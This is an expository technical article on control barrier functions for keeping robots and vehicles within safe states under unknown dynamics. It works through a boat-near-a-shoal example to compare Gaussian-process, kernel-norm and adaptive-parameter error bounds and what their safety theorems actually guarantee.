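# Barrier functions that learn unknown dynamics while the system runs

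## What a barrier function guarantees and why it needs a model

A control barrier function is a mathematical test used to keep a machine within a set of safe states while another program steers it. Engineers have applied it to adaptive cruise control, walking robots and quadrotors. Before an action goes to the motors, a small program checks whether it would let the machine move towards a forbidden region too fast, and corrects it if so. The check relies on a model of how the machine responds to actions. A wrong model can let a dangerous action through, so in much recent work the controller estimates the missing part of the model while the machine runs. Whether safety is still guaranteed depends on what we assume about the missing part.

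Control theory describes a machine by its state x, a list of the numbers that matter at one instant (a car's position and speed, say). The input u is whatever the controller may choose, such as a motor torque. The dynamics are the rule that gives ẋ, the rate at which the state changes. Papers on barrier functions nearly always write the rule as

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f is the motion that happens without any input and g is the strength with which the input acts.

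The designers then pick a function h that is positive at good states and negative at bad ones. The safe set is the set of states where h is zero or positive. For a Segway, *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, 2019) defines h as a squared tilt limit minus the square of the tilt and minus a multiple of the square of the tilt rate, so h shrinks as the machine leans further or tips faster. The guarantee is forward invariance, which means that a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), the field's usual reference, defines safety this way. The guarantee does not ensure that the machine gets anywhere useful, and it does not cover hazards that the designers left out of h.

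### The barrier condition

The mathematics goes back to a 1942 paper in German by Mitio Nagumo, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. In its modern form, Nagumo's result is that the set is invariant if h is not falling at any state where h = 0, so only the boundary needs checking. This test requires the slope of h to be nonzero on the boundary. *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) gives the example h = x³ with ẋ = −1, where the slope is zero at x = 0. The rate of change of h, −3x², is also zero there, so the test passes even though x continues through zero and leaves the set.

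A test that applies only at the boundary is also of little use for steering, because it gives no advice until the last moment. Versions from the 2000s asked that h never fall at all, anywhere in the safe set. That is safe and far too strict: a car under such a rule could never close any of the gap to the car ahead. The modern condition lets h fall, at a rate that shrinks to zero at the boundary:

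ḣ ≥ −γh, with γ a positive constant.

If every state has some allowed input that satisfies this condition, h is a control barrier function. The general definition replaces γh with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero, but the linear form is common in practice. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), for example, uses the linear form.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the inequality holds at every instant along the system's path, and define w(t) = exp(γt)·h(x(t)). By the product rule,

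ẇ = exp(γt)·(ḣ + γh),

and the condition makes the bracket zero or positive. So w never drops below its starting value, which is h(x(0)). Dividing by exp(γt) gives

h(x(t)) ≥ exp(−γt)·h(x(0)) ≥ 0.

The same lower bound applies if the system starts slightly outside the safe set. In that case h(x(0)) is negative and the bound rises towards zero, so the state either returns to the safe set or gets ever closer to it. Ames and colleagues consider this useful in practice because noise and modelling errors push real machines out of the safe set.

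To use the condition, a controller runs a safety filter. Given a proposed input u_des, the filter solves

minimise (u − u_des)² over the allowed inputs u,
subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x).

The left side of the constraint is ḣ, written out with the chain rule (∇h is the vector of slopes of h). The constraint is linear in u and the cost is quadratic in u, so this is a quadratic program, which a small computer can solve many times a second. Without limits on u, the solution has a formula, which Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) derive for the case u_des = 0 in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*. With limits, the problem may be infeasible, meaning that no allowed input satisfies the constraint. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, still treat feasibility as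 an open design problem even for linear systems, where safety and actuator limits can conflict.

### A boat near a shoal

The smallest example that shows everything has one state and one input:

ẋ = u + d(x), safe set x ≥ 0, h(x) = x, γ = 1.

Picture a boat x metres from the edge of a shoal. The captain chooses the speed u through the water, and d(x) is the current, negative when it sets towards the shoal. The nominal model is ẋ = u, and d is the residual dynamics, the difference between the true dynamics and that model. Since h = x, the barrier condition reads u + d(x) ≥ −x, and the filter comes down to

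u = the larger of u_des and −x − d(x).

Suppose the current is known to be −0.5 m/s everywhere. Two metres from the edge, the captain asks for −3 m/s, but the filter allows only −1.5 m/s. The current adds −0.5 m/s, so the boat approaches the edge at 2 m/s. If the captain keeps asking for −3 m/s, the distance after t seconds is 2·exp(−t) metres, which approaches zero but never reaches it. At the edge, the filter would command +0.5 m/s, exactly enough to hold the boat against the current. If the engine can manage only 0.4 m/s, then within 0.1 m of the edge it cannot deliver any command that meets the filter's condition.

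Now suppose nobody told the filter about the current. It takes d to be zero and commands u = −x, so the boat in fact moves at

ẋ = −x − 0.5.

Starting from 2 m, the distance is 2.5·exp(−t) − 0.5. It reaches zero after 1.6 seconds, and the boat ends up half a metre inside the shoal. The condition holds throughout in the filter's calculations. The full error in d carries over into ḣ, and the final breach equals that error divided by γ. A larger γ would make the breach shallower, but it would also let the boat approach faster.

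Xu and colleagues prove the general result that, under a small enough persistent disturbance, the system stays in an enlarged set instead of the original one, and the enlargement grows with the disturbance. *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, 2020) extends this idea to learned models by turning a bound on the learning error into a bound on how much safety degrades.

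In 2019, Taylor and colleagues changed the mass and electrical parameters of a simulated Segway by up to 15% while the filter kept using the original values, and h fell below zero twice. They also point out that part of the model error multiplies the input. If the boat's propeller delivers 10% less thrust than the model predicts, the error grows with the commanded speed, so an error bound that holds at low throttle fails at high throttle. The boat example leaves this out by assuming that the effect of the input u is known.

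The repair is easy to write down. Let d̂ be the estimate of d, and let e be an error bound, a number that the gap between d̂ and d is claimed not to exceed. Require

u + d̂(x) − e ≥ −x.

If the claim is true, then u + d(x) ≥ −x and the guarantee holds again. With d̂ = 0 and e = 0.5, the boat is safe. A more cautious e = 3 also keeps it safe, but makes the filter too restrictive to be of much use. Against the real current of −0.5, the filter never lets the boat come nearer than 2.5 m, and if the boat starts inside one metre with an engine that can reach only 2 m/s, the engine cannot produce any input the filter allows. The difficulty is finding an e that is both valid and small.

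### The Lipschitz constant

A finite number of measurements can bound d elsewhere only if something limits how fast d can vary. The usual limit is a Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. Suppose the boat measures a current of −0.5 m/s at 2 m, and L is 0.3 m/s per metre. Then the current lies between −0.8 and −0.2 m/s at 1 m, and between −1.1 and +0.1 m/s at the edge. An estimate of −0.5 with e = 0.6 is safe there. But if the true constant is 1, the current at the edge could be −2.5 m/s, and a filter that allows for an error of only 0.6 could let the boat cross the edge at 1.4 m/s.

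Some continuous functions have no such constant. The square root of x rises by 0.1 between x = 0 and x = 0.01, a ratio of 10, and by 0.01 between x = 0 and x = 0.0001, a ratio of 100. The ratio grows without bound as the interval shrinks toward zero. A function that jumps has no such constant either.

Assumptions of this kind are called regularity assumptions, and they serve three separate purposes in this literature. Papers often state them in a single line, so readers can easily miss that the assumptions can fail to serve one purpose while still serving the others.

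Konda and colleagues note that continuous dynamics guarantee that a path exists but allow more than one from the same starting point. For example, with u = 0, a current that is zero at every safe state and −√|x| over the shoal satisfies the barrier condition throughout the safe set. Yet a boat at the edge can either stay there for ever or drift onto the shoal along x(t) = −t²/4, because both paths satisfy the equation. Nagumo had already excluded such cases by requiring that the dynamics just outside the set differ from those at the nearest point inside by at most a constant times the distance. The theorem in Ames and colleagues excludes them by assuming that f, g and the controller are Lipschitz. Xu and colleagues prove that the controller stays Lipschitz even though the filter switches on and off, provided that the input affects ḣ at every state and inputs have no limits.

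A Lipschitz assumption lets measurements at some states bound the dynamics at unmeasured ones, as in the example of the current above. *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt, 2017), whose system has the same added term d(x) as the boat, calls the assumption necessary for extending what has been learned to unexplored states. The assumption also allows the barrier condition to be checked on a grid instead of everywhere, with a margin at each grid point. If ḣ varies by at most 0.3 per metre, γ is 1 and the grid spacing is 0.1 m, the margin for the boat is (0.3 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.13 m/s. In this field, "unknown" dynamics usually still have a known limit on how fast they change from state to state. For example, the first assumption in *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Unknown Sampled-Data Systems via Control Barrier Functions* (2021) is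 that the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics are known.

**Limited change between measurements.** A digital controller reads the state, sets an input and holds it until the next reading. Suppose the boat's filter runs only every 1.5 seconds. At 2 m from the shoal, the filter correctly permits an approach at 2 m/s, and 1.5 seconds later the boat is a metre inside it. In *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) compute the extra margin that prevents this, which is a sum of Lipschitz constants multiplied by the time step and the system's top speed. For the boat with L = 0.3, a top speed of 3 m/s and a step of 0.1 s, the constants are 0.3 for the current and 1 for the term γh, so the margin is (0.3 + 1) × 0.1 × 3 = 0.39 m/s. With γ = 1, the filter may then keep the boat 0.39 m from the edge. The paper also gives a margin at most half as large, by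 bounding the second derivative of h instead.

### Jumps in state and jumps in time

A jump in state is a discontinuity of the dynamics at some state, present at all times. *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (2009), a tutorial, gives the everyday example of a brick sliding on a ramp. Friction of constant size always opposes the brick's motion, so it reverses direction as the velocity passes through zero, and no Lipschitz constant bounds that change. With enough friction, a real brick stops and stays put, but the equation at zero velocity has gravity accelerating it down the ramp, so no ordinary smooth solution matches what the brick does. Because the jump is always at the same state, someone who measures on both sides of it can find it, and the old measurements remain valid.

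A jump in time is a sudden switch to different dynamics. When a tyre bursts, for example, the speed and steering angle that kept a car in its lane a second earlier now take it off the road. Measurements taken before the burst no longer describe how the car moves.

A Lipschitz constant in x does not protect against sudden changes in time. If someone upstream of the boat opens a sluice, the current could go from −0.5 to −2 m/s at every x at once. The current is the same everywhere both before and after the change, so L = 0 both times, but an estimate that was perfect is suddenly wrong by 1.5 m/s until the controller detects the change. The three jobs above all concern d as a function of x alone, so a guarantee against sudden change in time needs a separate assumption about it.

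### From a fixed worst case to learning on the run

The older way to handle model error is to fix one error bound e large enough for the worst case and accept that the system will avoid some states that are actually safe. Taylor and colleagues, in the Segway paper, argue that such robust filters may restrict a system too much. They say adaptive barrier functions, which update unknown parameters in a known formula, can handle arbitrarily large parameter errors, but only for a restricted class of model uncertainty. Panja (2024), in *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions*, says the adaptive versions are needed because parameters drift with the operating environment, and a filter designed around fixed values can fail.

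Learning was meant to provide a bound that starts large and shrinks with data. Wang and colleagues began with a small certified region and had a simulated quadrotor fly to the state in it where the predictions of a Gaussian process (a statistical model that gives a standard deviation for each prediction) were most uncertain. They updated the model there, enlarged the region, and repeated the process until the region stopped growing. The Segway team instead trained neural networks between runs. After ten simulated experiments, the networks predicted enough of the error to keep h above zero, and three runs on the physical machine brought a visible improvement.

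More recent work trains the model during the run. *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (2025) describes a 38-gram quadrotor in turbulent wind of 18 km/h, with a neural model that trains online and a filter that solves its optimisation 100 times a second. The paper's adaptive baselines could not follow a time-varying residual, even with more data. In the physical experiments of *Neural Barriers* (2026), a baseline controller that adapted to uncertain dynamics still violated the safety constraint when the dynamics changed drastically. The online learner did better, but its predictions came close to the measured residual only from about 35 seconds into the run, and until then any guarantee has to come from the error bound.

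## Gaussian-process barrier functions and the kernel-norm assumption

A Gaussian process gives the safety filter an error bound that is small where the boat has taken many readings of the current and large where it has taken none. Where the bound is small, the filter lets the boat approach the shoal quickly. The bound also depends on a multiplier, β, which the readings alone do not determine. It comes from a theorem that, in most of this literature, assumes the residual has a finite kernel norm. This assumption fails for a residual that jumps.

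### From readings to a prediction

The boat has no current meter, but it can work out the current from its own movement. Suppose it is 1.00 m from the shoal, commands −0.2 m/s, and a tenth of a second later is at 0.95 m. It moved at −0.5 m/s, so subtracting the commanded −0.2 m/s gives a current of about −0.3 m/s. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, get their data the same way, by subtracting the rate of change of h that the nominal model predicts from the measured rate. They learn only this one number, the error in ḣ, however many states the machine has, which is much easier than learning all the dynamics. The readings are slightly wrong because they are taken over a finite interval, and the theory treats this measurement error as random noise around zero.

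A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(x, x′) states how strongly the values at x and x′ vary together. A popular choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s²·exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)),

where s is the typical size of the current and ℓ is the distance over which it changes appreciably. Take s = 0.5 m/s and ℓ = 1 m for the boat. After N readings, the prediction at x has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

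μ(x) = kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹z,
σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k.

Here z is the list of readings, K holds the kernel values between every pair of reading positions, k holds those between x and each reading position, I is the identity matrix, and σₙ is the size of the noise.

With a single reading of −0.3 m/s at x = 1 and noise of 0.05 m/s, σ at that point is 0.05 m/s. Half a metre closer to the shoal, μ is −0.26 and σ is 0.24. At the edge, μ is −0.18 and σ is 0.40. Far from any reading, μ returns to zero and σ to 0.5.

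The readings z do not appear in the formula for σ. If the boat had measured −3 m/s instead of −0.3 m/s, σ would be the same, as long as nobody refits the kernel. So σ depends on where the boat has measured, not on whether the measurements agree with the model. If someone opens a sluice upstream and the current changes everywhere, σ stays as small as before.

### The tightened barrier condition

The theorems in this literature have the form

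|d(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x).

With μ as the estimate and βσ as the error bound e, the boat's barrier condition becomes

u + μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ −x.

Suppose that at half a metre from the shoal the boat has μ = −0.3 and σ = 0.1. The condition is then u ≥ −0.2 + 0.1β. With β = 2 the filter requires u ≥ 0, so the captain may stop the engine and drift. With β = 5 it requires u ≥ 0.3, so the boat has to drive away from the shoal. An engine limited to 0.2 m/s cannot do this, and can satisfy the condition only if β is at most 4. If the true current is −0.3 m/s, a filter that used this exact value would let the boat head for the shoal at up to 0.2 m/s through the water.

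### What the kernel norm measures

The kernel norm measures a function's size and roughness relative to a kernel. To define it, Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, split the kernel into basic shapes φ₁, φ₂, … with weights λ₁, λ₂, …:

k(x, x′) = λ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + λ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …

If the residual is d = c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + …, the square of its kernel norm is

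‖d‖² = c₁²/λ₁ + c₂²/λ₂ + …

A smooth kernel gives tiny weights to shapes that oscillate quickly. Dividing by a tiny weight means that even a faint oscillation adds a lot to the sum, and for many functions the sum is infinite.

Step functions are among them, and an inequality that Castañeda and colleagues put in a footnote shows why. For any two points,

|d(x) − d(x′)| ≤ ‖d‖·ρ, where ρ² = k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′).

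For the boat's kernel, ρ is 0.44 when the points are a metre apart, 0.05 at ten centimetres and 0.005 at one centimetre. If the current jumps from −0.5 to −2 m/s where a side channel joins, the left side of the inequality stays at 1.5 for any two points on either side of the jump, however close together they are. The norm must therefore be at least 3.4 for points a metre apart, at least 30 at ten centimetres and at least 300 at one centimetre. This lower bound grows without limit as the points get closer, so no finite norm is large enough. The same argument works for every continuous kernel, because ρ always shrinks to zero as the points meet.

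A bound on the kernel norm is also a stronger assumption than a Lipschitz constant. For nearby points, ρ is close to s/ℓ times the distance between them, so a current with norm at most B has a slope of at most Bs/ℓ. For the boat, B = 1 implies a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 m/s per metre. But a current can have a Lipschitz constant without having a finite norm. Lederer and colleagues point out that the squared exponential kernel's function space contains only analytic functions, which are so smooth that their values on any short stretch determine them everywhere else. A current that is steady beyond 2 m and strengthens at a constant rate closer in has a Lipschitz constant, but the corner at 2 m makes its norm infinite. The rougher Matérn kernels can admit corners but not jumps.

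Papers often soften the assumption by noting that, for most kernels in use, the function space is dense among continuous functions, as Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020) do in *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*. Some function with a finite norm therefore comes as close as you like to the current with the corner. But the norm grows without limit as the match improves, and calculating β requires a specific value for the norm.

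The meaning of B also depends on the kernel. For a current with a slope of 0.3 m/s per metre, B must be at least 0.6 if ℓ is 1 m and at least 3 if ℓ is 5 m. Lederer and colleagues warn that a controller can violate its own assumption if it refits ℓ to new data but keeps B fixed.

### Getting β from a norm bound

Suppose an engineer can supply a B with ‖d‖ ≤ B, which is often doubtful. Castañeda and colleagues then use

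β = √(2B² + 300κ·ln³((N + 1)/δ)),

a formula that goes back to work by Srinivas and colleagues in 2010. Here δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and κ, the maximum information gain, measures how much N + 1 readings could reveal about the unknown function. With N + 1 = 100, δ = 0.05 and κ = 1, the logarithm is 7.60 and its cube is 439, so β is about 363. B hardly affects the result: raising it from 1 to 10 adds less than 0.3.

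With β = 363, the filter requires the boat to retreat at 36 m/s when it is half a metre from the shoal. To satisfy the filter with its 0.2 m/s engine, the boat would have to reduce σ to 0.0011 m/s, which takes about 8,000 readings at one spot. Repeated readings reduce σ roughly as 0.05/√N, so 2,000 would be enough if β stayed fixed, but β also grows with N. The 8,000 figure is still too low because it holds κ at 1. With the boat's kernel and noise, a hundred readings at one spot raise κ to at least 4.6 and β to about 780.

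Much of this size is slack in the proof. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, restate a tighter formula by Chowdhury and Gopalan:

β = B + R√(2(Γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where R is the scale of the noise and Γ is again an information gain. With B = 1, R = 0.05 and Γ = 1, β is only 1.16. The catch is that the formula holds only if we compute σ as though the noise variance were slightly above 1. For the boat the true variance is 0.0025, so σ comes out much too large.

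Reed and colleagues avoid this by splitting the error into a part due to missing data and a part due to noise. If the noise never exceeds a known size, they can bound both parts with certainty, so no δ is needed. In the worst case, every reading is wrong in the same direction, so averaging does not reduce the error, and noise of up to 0.05 m/s can shift the boat's estimate by as much.

### Getting β from a prior

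Lederer and colleagues assume that d is a random sample from the Gaussian process and has a known Lipschitz constant, so they don't need B. The uncertainty about d at any single point is then Gaussian. To get a bound that holds at all points at once, they lay a grid of spacing τ over the region and divide δ among its M points, which gives a multiplier of √(2·ln(M/δ)). Between grid points, the Lipschitz constants limit how much d, μ and σ² can change, which adds a small extra term.

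With δ = 0.05 and a grid spacing of one centimetre over a ten-metre stretch of water, M is 500 and the multiplier is 4.3. A spacing of one nanometre makes M ten million times larger, but the multiplier only rises to 7.1. At that spacing, the extra term after 99 readings is at most about 0.012 m/s. A poor Lipschitz constant therefore does little harm, since a finer grid can compensate for it.

The table compares the resulting error bounds at one spot after the boat has taken 99 readings there. The bounds assume B = 1, an information gain of 1 and, where it applies, δ = 0.05.

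| Bound | Multiplier of σ | σ (m/s) | Error bound (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castañeda and colleagues | 363 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 1.16 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Reed and colleagues, certain | at most 1, plus 0.05 for noise | 0.005 | 0.055 |
| Lederer and colleagues | 7.1, plus 0.012 for the grid | 0.005 | 0.05 |

The 5% risk means different things in different rows. In the bounds of Castañeda and colleagues and of Chowdhury and Gopalan, the current is fixed and only the noise is random. If the boat repeated its data collection many times in the same water, the bound would hold everywhere in at least 95% of the repetitions. In the bound of Lederer and colleagues, the current is random too, so the 95% is an average over the currents the prior could produce, and the probability for the actual current may be lower.

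Lederer and colleagues consider their assumption the weaker one. They count every continuous function as a possible sample under the squared exponential kernel, whereas a random sample has a finite norm with probability zero. But their assumption is stricter than this suggests, because samples from this prior, though they can come close to any continuous function, are smooth with probability one. A current with a corner is therefore not a typical sample either. The result also depends on the engineer's choice of s and ℓ. Engineers usually fit these to the data, and Lederer and colleagues warn that with few readings the fit can make σ too small. To prevent this, they constrain the fit so that the prior allows values and slopes as large as the engineer thinks possible.

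### Noise that is not Gaussian

Lederer and colleagues assume Gaussian noise. Most norm-based bounds allow the wider class of sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Some sensors and forecasts produce large errors more often than this class allows. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds for four classes of noise: sub-Gaussian, bounded, sub-exponential (with somewhat heavier tails, as in errors of wind-power forecasts) and noise for which we know only the variance. It also extends the sub-Gaussian bound to noise that is correlated from one reading to the next, which matters for a machine that reads the same sensor many times a second.

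Like Reed and colleagues, they separate missing data from noise:

error ≤ B·σ̃(x) + noise term,

where σ̃ is the part of σ that remains after removing the effect of noise. The class of noise changes only the noise term, but it can change it a great deal. On the ten-metre stretch with a one-centimetre grid and δ = 0.05, the multiplier in that term is 4.6 for sub-Gaussian noise and 142 if we know only the variance. Refining the grid to a thousandth of a millimetre raises these to 6.3 and about 14,000. So with heavy-tailed noise the fine grid is no longer nearly free.

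They also criticize the probabilistic bound of Reed and colleagues for holding only at each state separately. A moving boat passes through a continuum of states, and 95% confidence at each one does not guarantee 95% for the whole trip. The bound in the table that holds with certainty does not have this weakness. The 2026 bounds hold over the whole region, but they still assume B is known. In all the tighter norm-based formulas, B multiplies σ or σ̃ almost directly, so an error in B affects them more than it affects the formula that gives 363.

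### When the effect of the input is uncertain too

Let the boat's propeller now deliver 1 + b times the commanded speed, with b unknown:

ẋ = (1 + b)u + d.

The residual is then d + bu. Castañeda and colleagues give d and b a kernel each and combine them as k₁(x, x′) + u·u′·k₂(x, x′). The predicted residual is then a linear function of u, and its variance is a quadratic one. Write μ_d, σ_d, μ_b and σ_b for the means and standard deviations of d and b, and suppose that the errors in the two are uncorrelated. The barrier condition becomes

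(1 + μ_b)u + μ_d − β√(σ_d² + σ_b²u²) ≥ −x.

The square root is the length of the vector (σ_d, σ_b·u). A constraint that bounds the length of such a vector by a linear expression is a second-order cone constraint, so finding the smallest change to the captain's command that satisfies it is a second-order cone program. The ordinary safety filter's quadratic program is a special case. The new problem is still convex, so standard solvers find the best input quickly.

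More throttle now also increases the uncertainty. Suppose x = 0.5, μ_d = −0.3 and σ_d = 0.1 as before, and the propeller's estimated output is 90% of the commanded speed, with σ_b = 0.1. For β = 5 the filter requires u ≥ 0.37 instead of 0.3. For β = 10 no throttle setting satisfies the condition, however powerful the engine. Each extra 1 m/s of command adds 0.9 m/s of expected speed away from the shoal, but at high throttle it also adds 1 m/s of possible error.

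A safe input therefore exists if the input's expected effect exceeds β times its uncertainty. For the boat, this condition is 1 + μ_b > βσ_b, which holds when β < 9. With several inputs, Castañeda and colleagues require at least one direction in which the condition holds. They test for this using λ†, the smallest eigenvalue of β²Σ − wwᵀ, where w is the predicted effect of the inputs on ḣ and Σ describes its uncertainty. If λ† is negative, a large enough input in the right direction satisfies the filter. They also derive an exact condition, which for the boat gives β ≤ 9.2. Between 9 and 9.2, the filter accepts only a limited range of throttle settings, because the boat then relies partly on the current being too weak to carry it onto the shoal.

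With β = 363, the boat's controller would have to estimate the propeller's effect to within about 0.25% before λ† became negative. The size of β therefore determines whether the method can work at all, as well as how cautious it is.

### Keeping a safe input available

A filter is pointwise feasible if it has a permitted input at the current state. The safety guarantee requires recursive feasibility, which means the filter also has a permitted input at every state the system later reaches. Ordinary operation does not ensure this, because the data it produces may not be the kind that keeps the filter feasible.

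Suppose the captain heads for the shoal at a steady u = −1, and that d and b are the same everywhere. Every reading then measures only d − b. If the initial standard deviations are 0.5 for d and 0.2 for b, even unlimited readings would reduce the standard deviation of b only to 0.19. When the boat reached the shoal, the filter would have thousands of data points but little information about the effect of reversing the engine.

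*Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022) solves this with event-triggered data collection. At each step the controller computes λ†. While λ† is clearly negative, the cone program chooses the input. When λ† rises to a threshold just below zero, the controller overrides the program, applies an input in the safest known direction, measures the response and adds it to the data. The controller also takes routine readings at fixed intervals. In the paper's cruise-control simulation, the car occasionally brakes while the road ahead is still clear, to learn how its brakes work.

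Their theorem states that the safe set is forward invariant with probability at least 1 − δ, even in regions where the system starts with no data. Besides the known norm bound, it needs several conditions:

- h must be a valid control barrier function for the true system as well as for the nominal model.
- λ† must be negative at the start, thanks to a good nominal model or a few readings nearby.
- The predicted effect of the input on ḣ must never be zero along the way, and a new reading must not cancel the safe direction that the controller has just tested.

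The theorem also places no limit on the input. In the proof, each test input is as large as necessary to outweigh the noise, although the error bound covers only inputs from a bounded set. The boat's engine can add at most 0.2 m/s. At that setting, with noise of 0.05 m/s and the current known, one reading gives an estimate of b with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the propeller works roughly as expected, β = 5 requires a standard deviation below 0.2. The boat therefore needs several readings instead of the one used in the proof, and it keeps moving while it takes them.

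If λ† is not negative at the start, the controller cannot identify a safe direction. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023) address this case in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*. Their controller uses the cone program whenever it is feasible. Otherwise it tries inputs to collect data, following a rule inspired by Bayesian optimisation, a technique for finding good settings of an unknown function in few trials. They prove that the program becomes feasible again, and the system stays safe, if the controller samples fast enough. The method therefore doesn't require a known safe input, but it does require a fast sensor and room to move during the trials. A boat drifting towards the shoal at 0.3 m/s moves 30 cm during ten trials of a tenth of a second each, but only 3 cm if each trial takes a hundredth of a second.

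### What the theorems promise

The main theorems differ in how much operating time their probability covers. Jagtap and colleagues cover all future time, but they do all their learning beforehand. They assume that the effect of the input is known, and they collect data by letting the system run with zero input from many starting states. They then replace σ(x) with its largest value in the region, so one poorly measured corner raises the error bound everywhere. Finally, a computer searches for a barrier function for which every state has a suitable input from a finite list. The search may fail or never end, but if it succeeds, input limits cannot leave the controller without a suitable input during operation.

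The system is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, where n is the number of states and ε is the risk accepted for each. With ε = 0.05, this lower bound is 0.95 for the boat, which has one state, and about 0.54 for a quadrotor model with twelve. Raising the quadrotor's bound to 0.95 would require an ε of about 0.004.

In *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020) learn the dynamics during operation and treat both the drift and the effect of the input as unknown. Like Lederer and colleagues, they assume the dynamics are a sample from the prior. When they choose an input, they require the barrier condition to hold with the desired probability only at the current state. The multiplier therefore comes from the normal distribution and is 1.64 for 95%. With this multiplier, the controller may still command about −0.04 m/s when the boat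 is half a metre from the shoal.

They then compute how long the input can be held constant before the filter has to run again. The calculation requires a spare margin in the barrier condition and a Lipschitz constant that holds with high probability. With a spare margin of 0.39 m/s, a Lipschitz constant of 0.3 and a boat speed of 3 m/s, the input can be held for 0.1 seconds, in line with the fixed time step of Breeden and colleagues. At 1 m/s with the same margin, it can be held for 0.29 seconds, so a slower boat can run its filter less often.

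Their probability applies to each of these intervals separately. If each of 100 intervals carries a 1% risk, the risks could add up to 100%, so the theorem gives no useful figure for a whole trip. It also doesn't guarantee that the cone program will stay feasible. If the program becomes infeasible, Dhiman and colleagues suggest that the system ask a human to take over or provide more data.

In the 2022 theorem of Castañeda and colleagues, a single δ covers all states, all inputs in the bounded set and every size of data set at once. A 5% risk therefore applies to the whole run, but this requires a larger multiplier. The run lasts only as long as the equations have a unique solution under the switching controller, and the proof shows only that this time is longer than zero.

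## Barrier functions that adapt unknown parameters

Adaptive barrier functions rely on a known formula for the residual instead of a kernel norm, and they update estimates of the formula's unknown parameters. Their guarantees hold with certainty, rather than with probability 1 − δ, if the formula is correct and the true parameters are constant.

### A known formula with unknown constants

The assumption is

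d(x) = φ(x)θ,

where φ is a known function of the state and θ is a constant, or a list of constants, that nobody knows exactly but that lies in a known bounded set. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, use the example of a car whose rolling friction at speed v is f₀ + f₁v + f₂v². The three coefficients are unknown, but the powers of v are not.

The simplest case for the boat is a current that is the same everywhere, so φ = 1 and θ is the current itself. One accurate reading then gives the current everywhere. With a Gaussian process whose length scale is 1 m, that reading would give almost no information about the current a few metres away. The current may also vary steeply. If a chart shows that it triples over a ten-centimetre ledge, the engineer can include that change in φ. The theorems need φ to be smooth enough for the equation of motion to have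 a single solution, but they don't use a bound on φ's slope to infer the current where the boat hasn't measured it.

### The composite function

Let θ̂ be the estimate, θ̃ = θ − θ̂ its error, and c a known bound on the size of the error at the start. Taylor and Ames subtract a weighted squared error from h:

H = h(x) − θ̃²/(2G).

The positive number G is the adaptation gain, which sets how fast the estimate moves. Since h is never less than H, the boat is safe as long as H stays at or above zero. The controller cannot compute H, because it doesn't know θ, but it can control how H changes. If θ is constant, the error changes only when the estimate does, and for the boat

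Ḣ = (u + φθ̂) + θ̃·(φ + (1/G)·dθ̂/dt).

The unknown error appears only in the second term. The update law dθ̂/dt = −Gφ makes that term zero whatever the error is. The filter then requires u + φθ̂ ≥ 0, which it can check, so H never falls. For H to start at or above zero, the gain G must be at least c²/(2h(x(0))), so a boat that starts close to the shoal has to adapt quickly.

Suppose the boat starts 2 m out with an estimate of zero, the true current is −0.5 m/s, and the engineer knows the error is at most 0.5. The smallest allowed gain is then 0.0625. If the captain keeps asking for full speed towards the shoal, the filter at first permits only u = 0, and the current carries the boat in at 0.5 m/s. The estimate falls by 0.0625 m/s every second, so the filter makes the engine push back harder. The estimate reaches −0.5 after 8 seconds, as the boat touches the edge and starts to move away.

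The estimate keeps falling past −0.5. After 16 seconds it is −1, the boat is back at 2 m, and the filter is driving it away from the shoal ever faster. The update law depends only on φ and the slope of h, not on any measurement of the current, and for this boat it always makes the estimate more pessimistic. Taylor and Ames acknowledge that the estimates need not converge or even stay bounded.

The paper's cruise-control simulation uses a barrier that is flat beyond a chosen distance from the edge of the safe set, so adaptation happens only near that edge. The estimates start at ten times the true friction, so the filter greatly overestimates how much friction will slow the car. A filter without adaptation lets the car get too close to the one ahead, but the adaptive filter keeps the required gap of 1.8 seconds. However, the optimisation only penalises exceeding the car's acceleration and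 braking limits and doesn't forbid it, so the result doesn't show that braking within those limits would have been enough.

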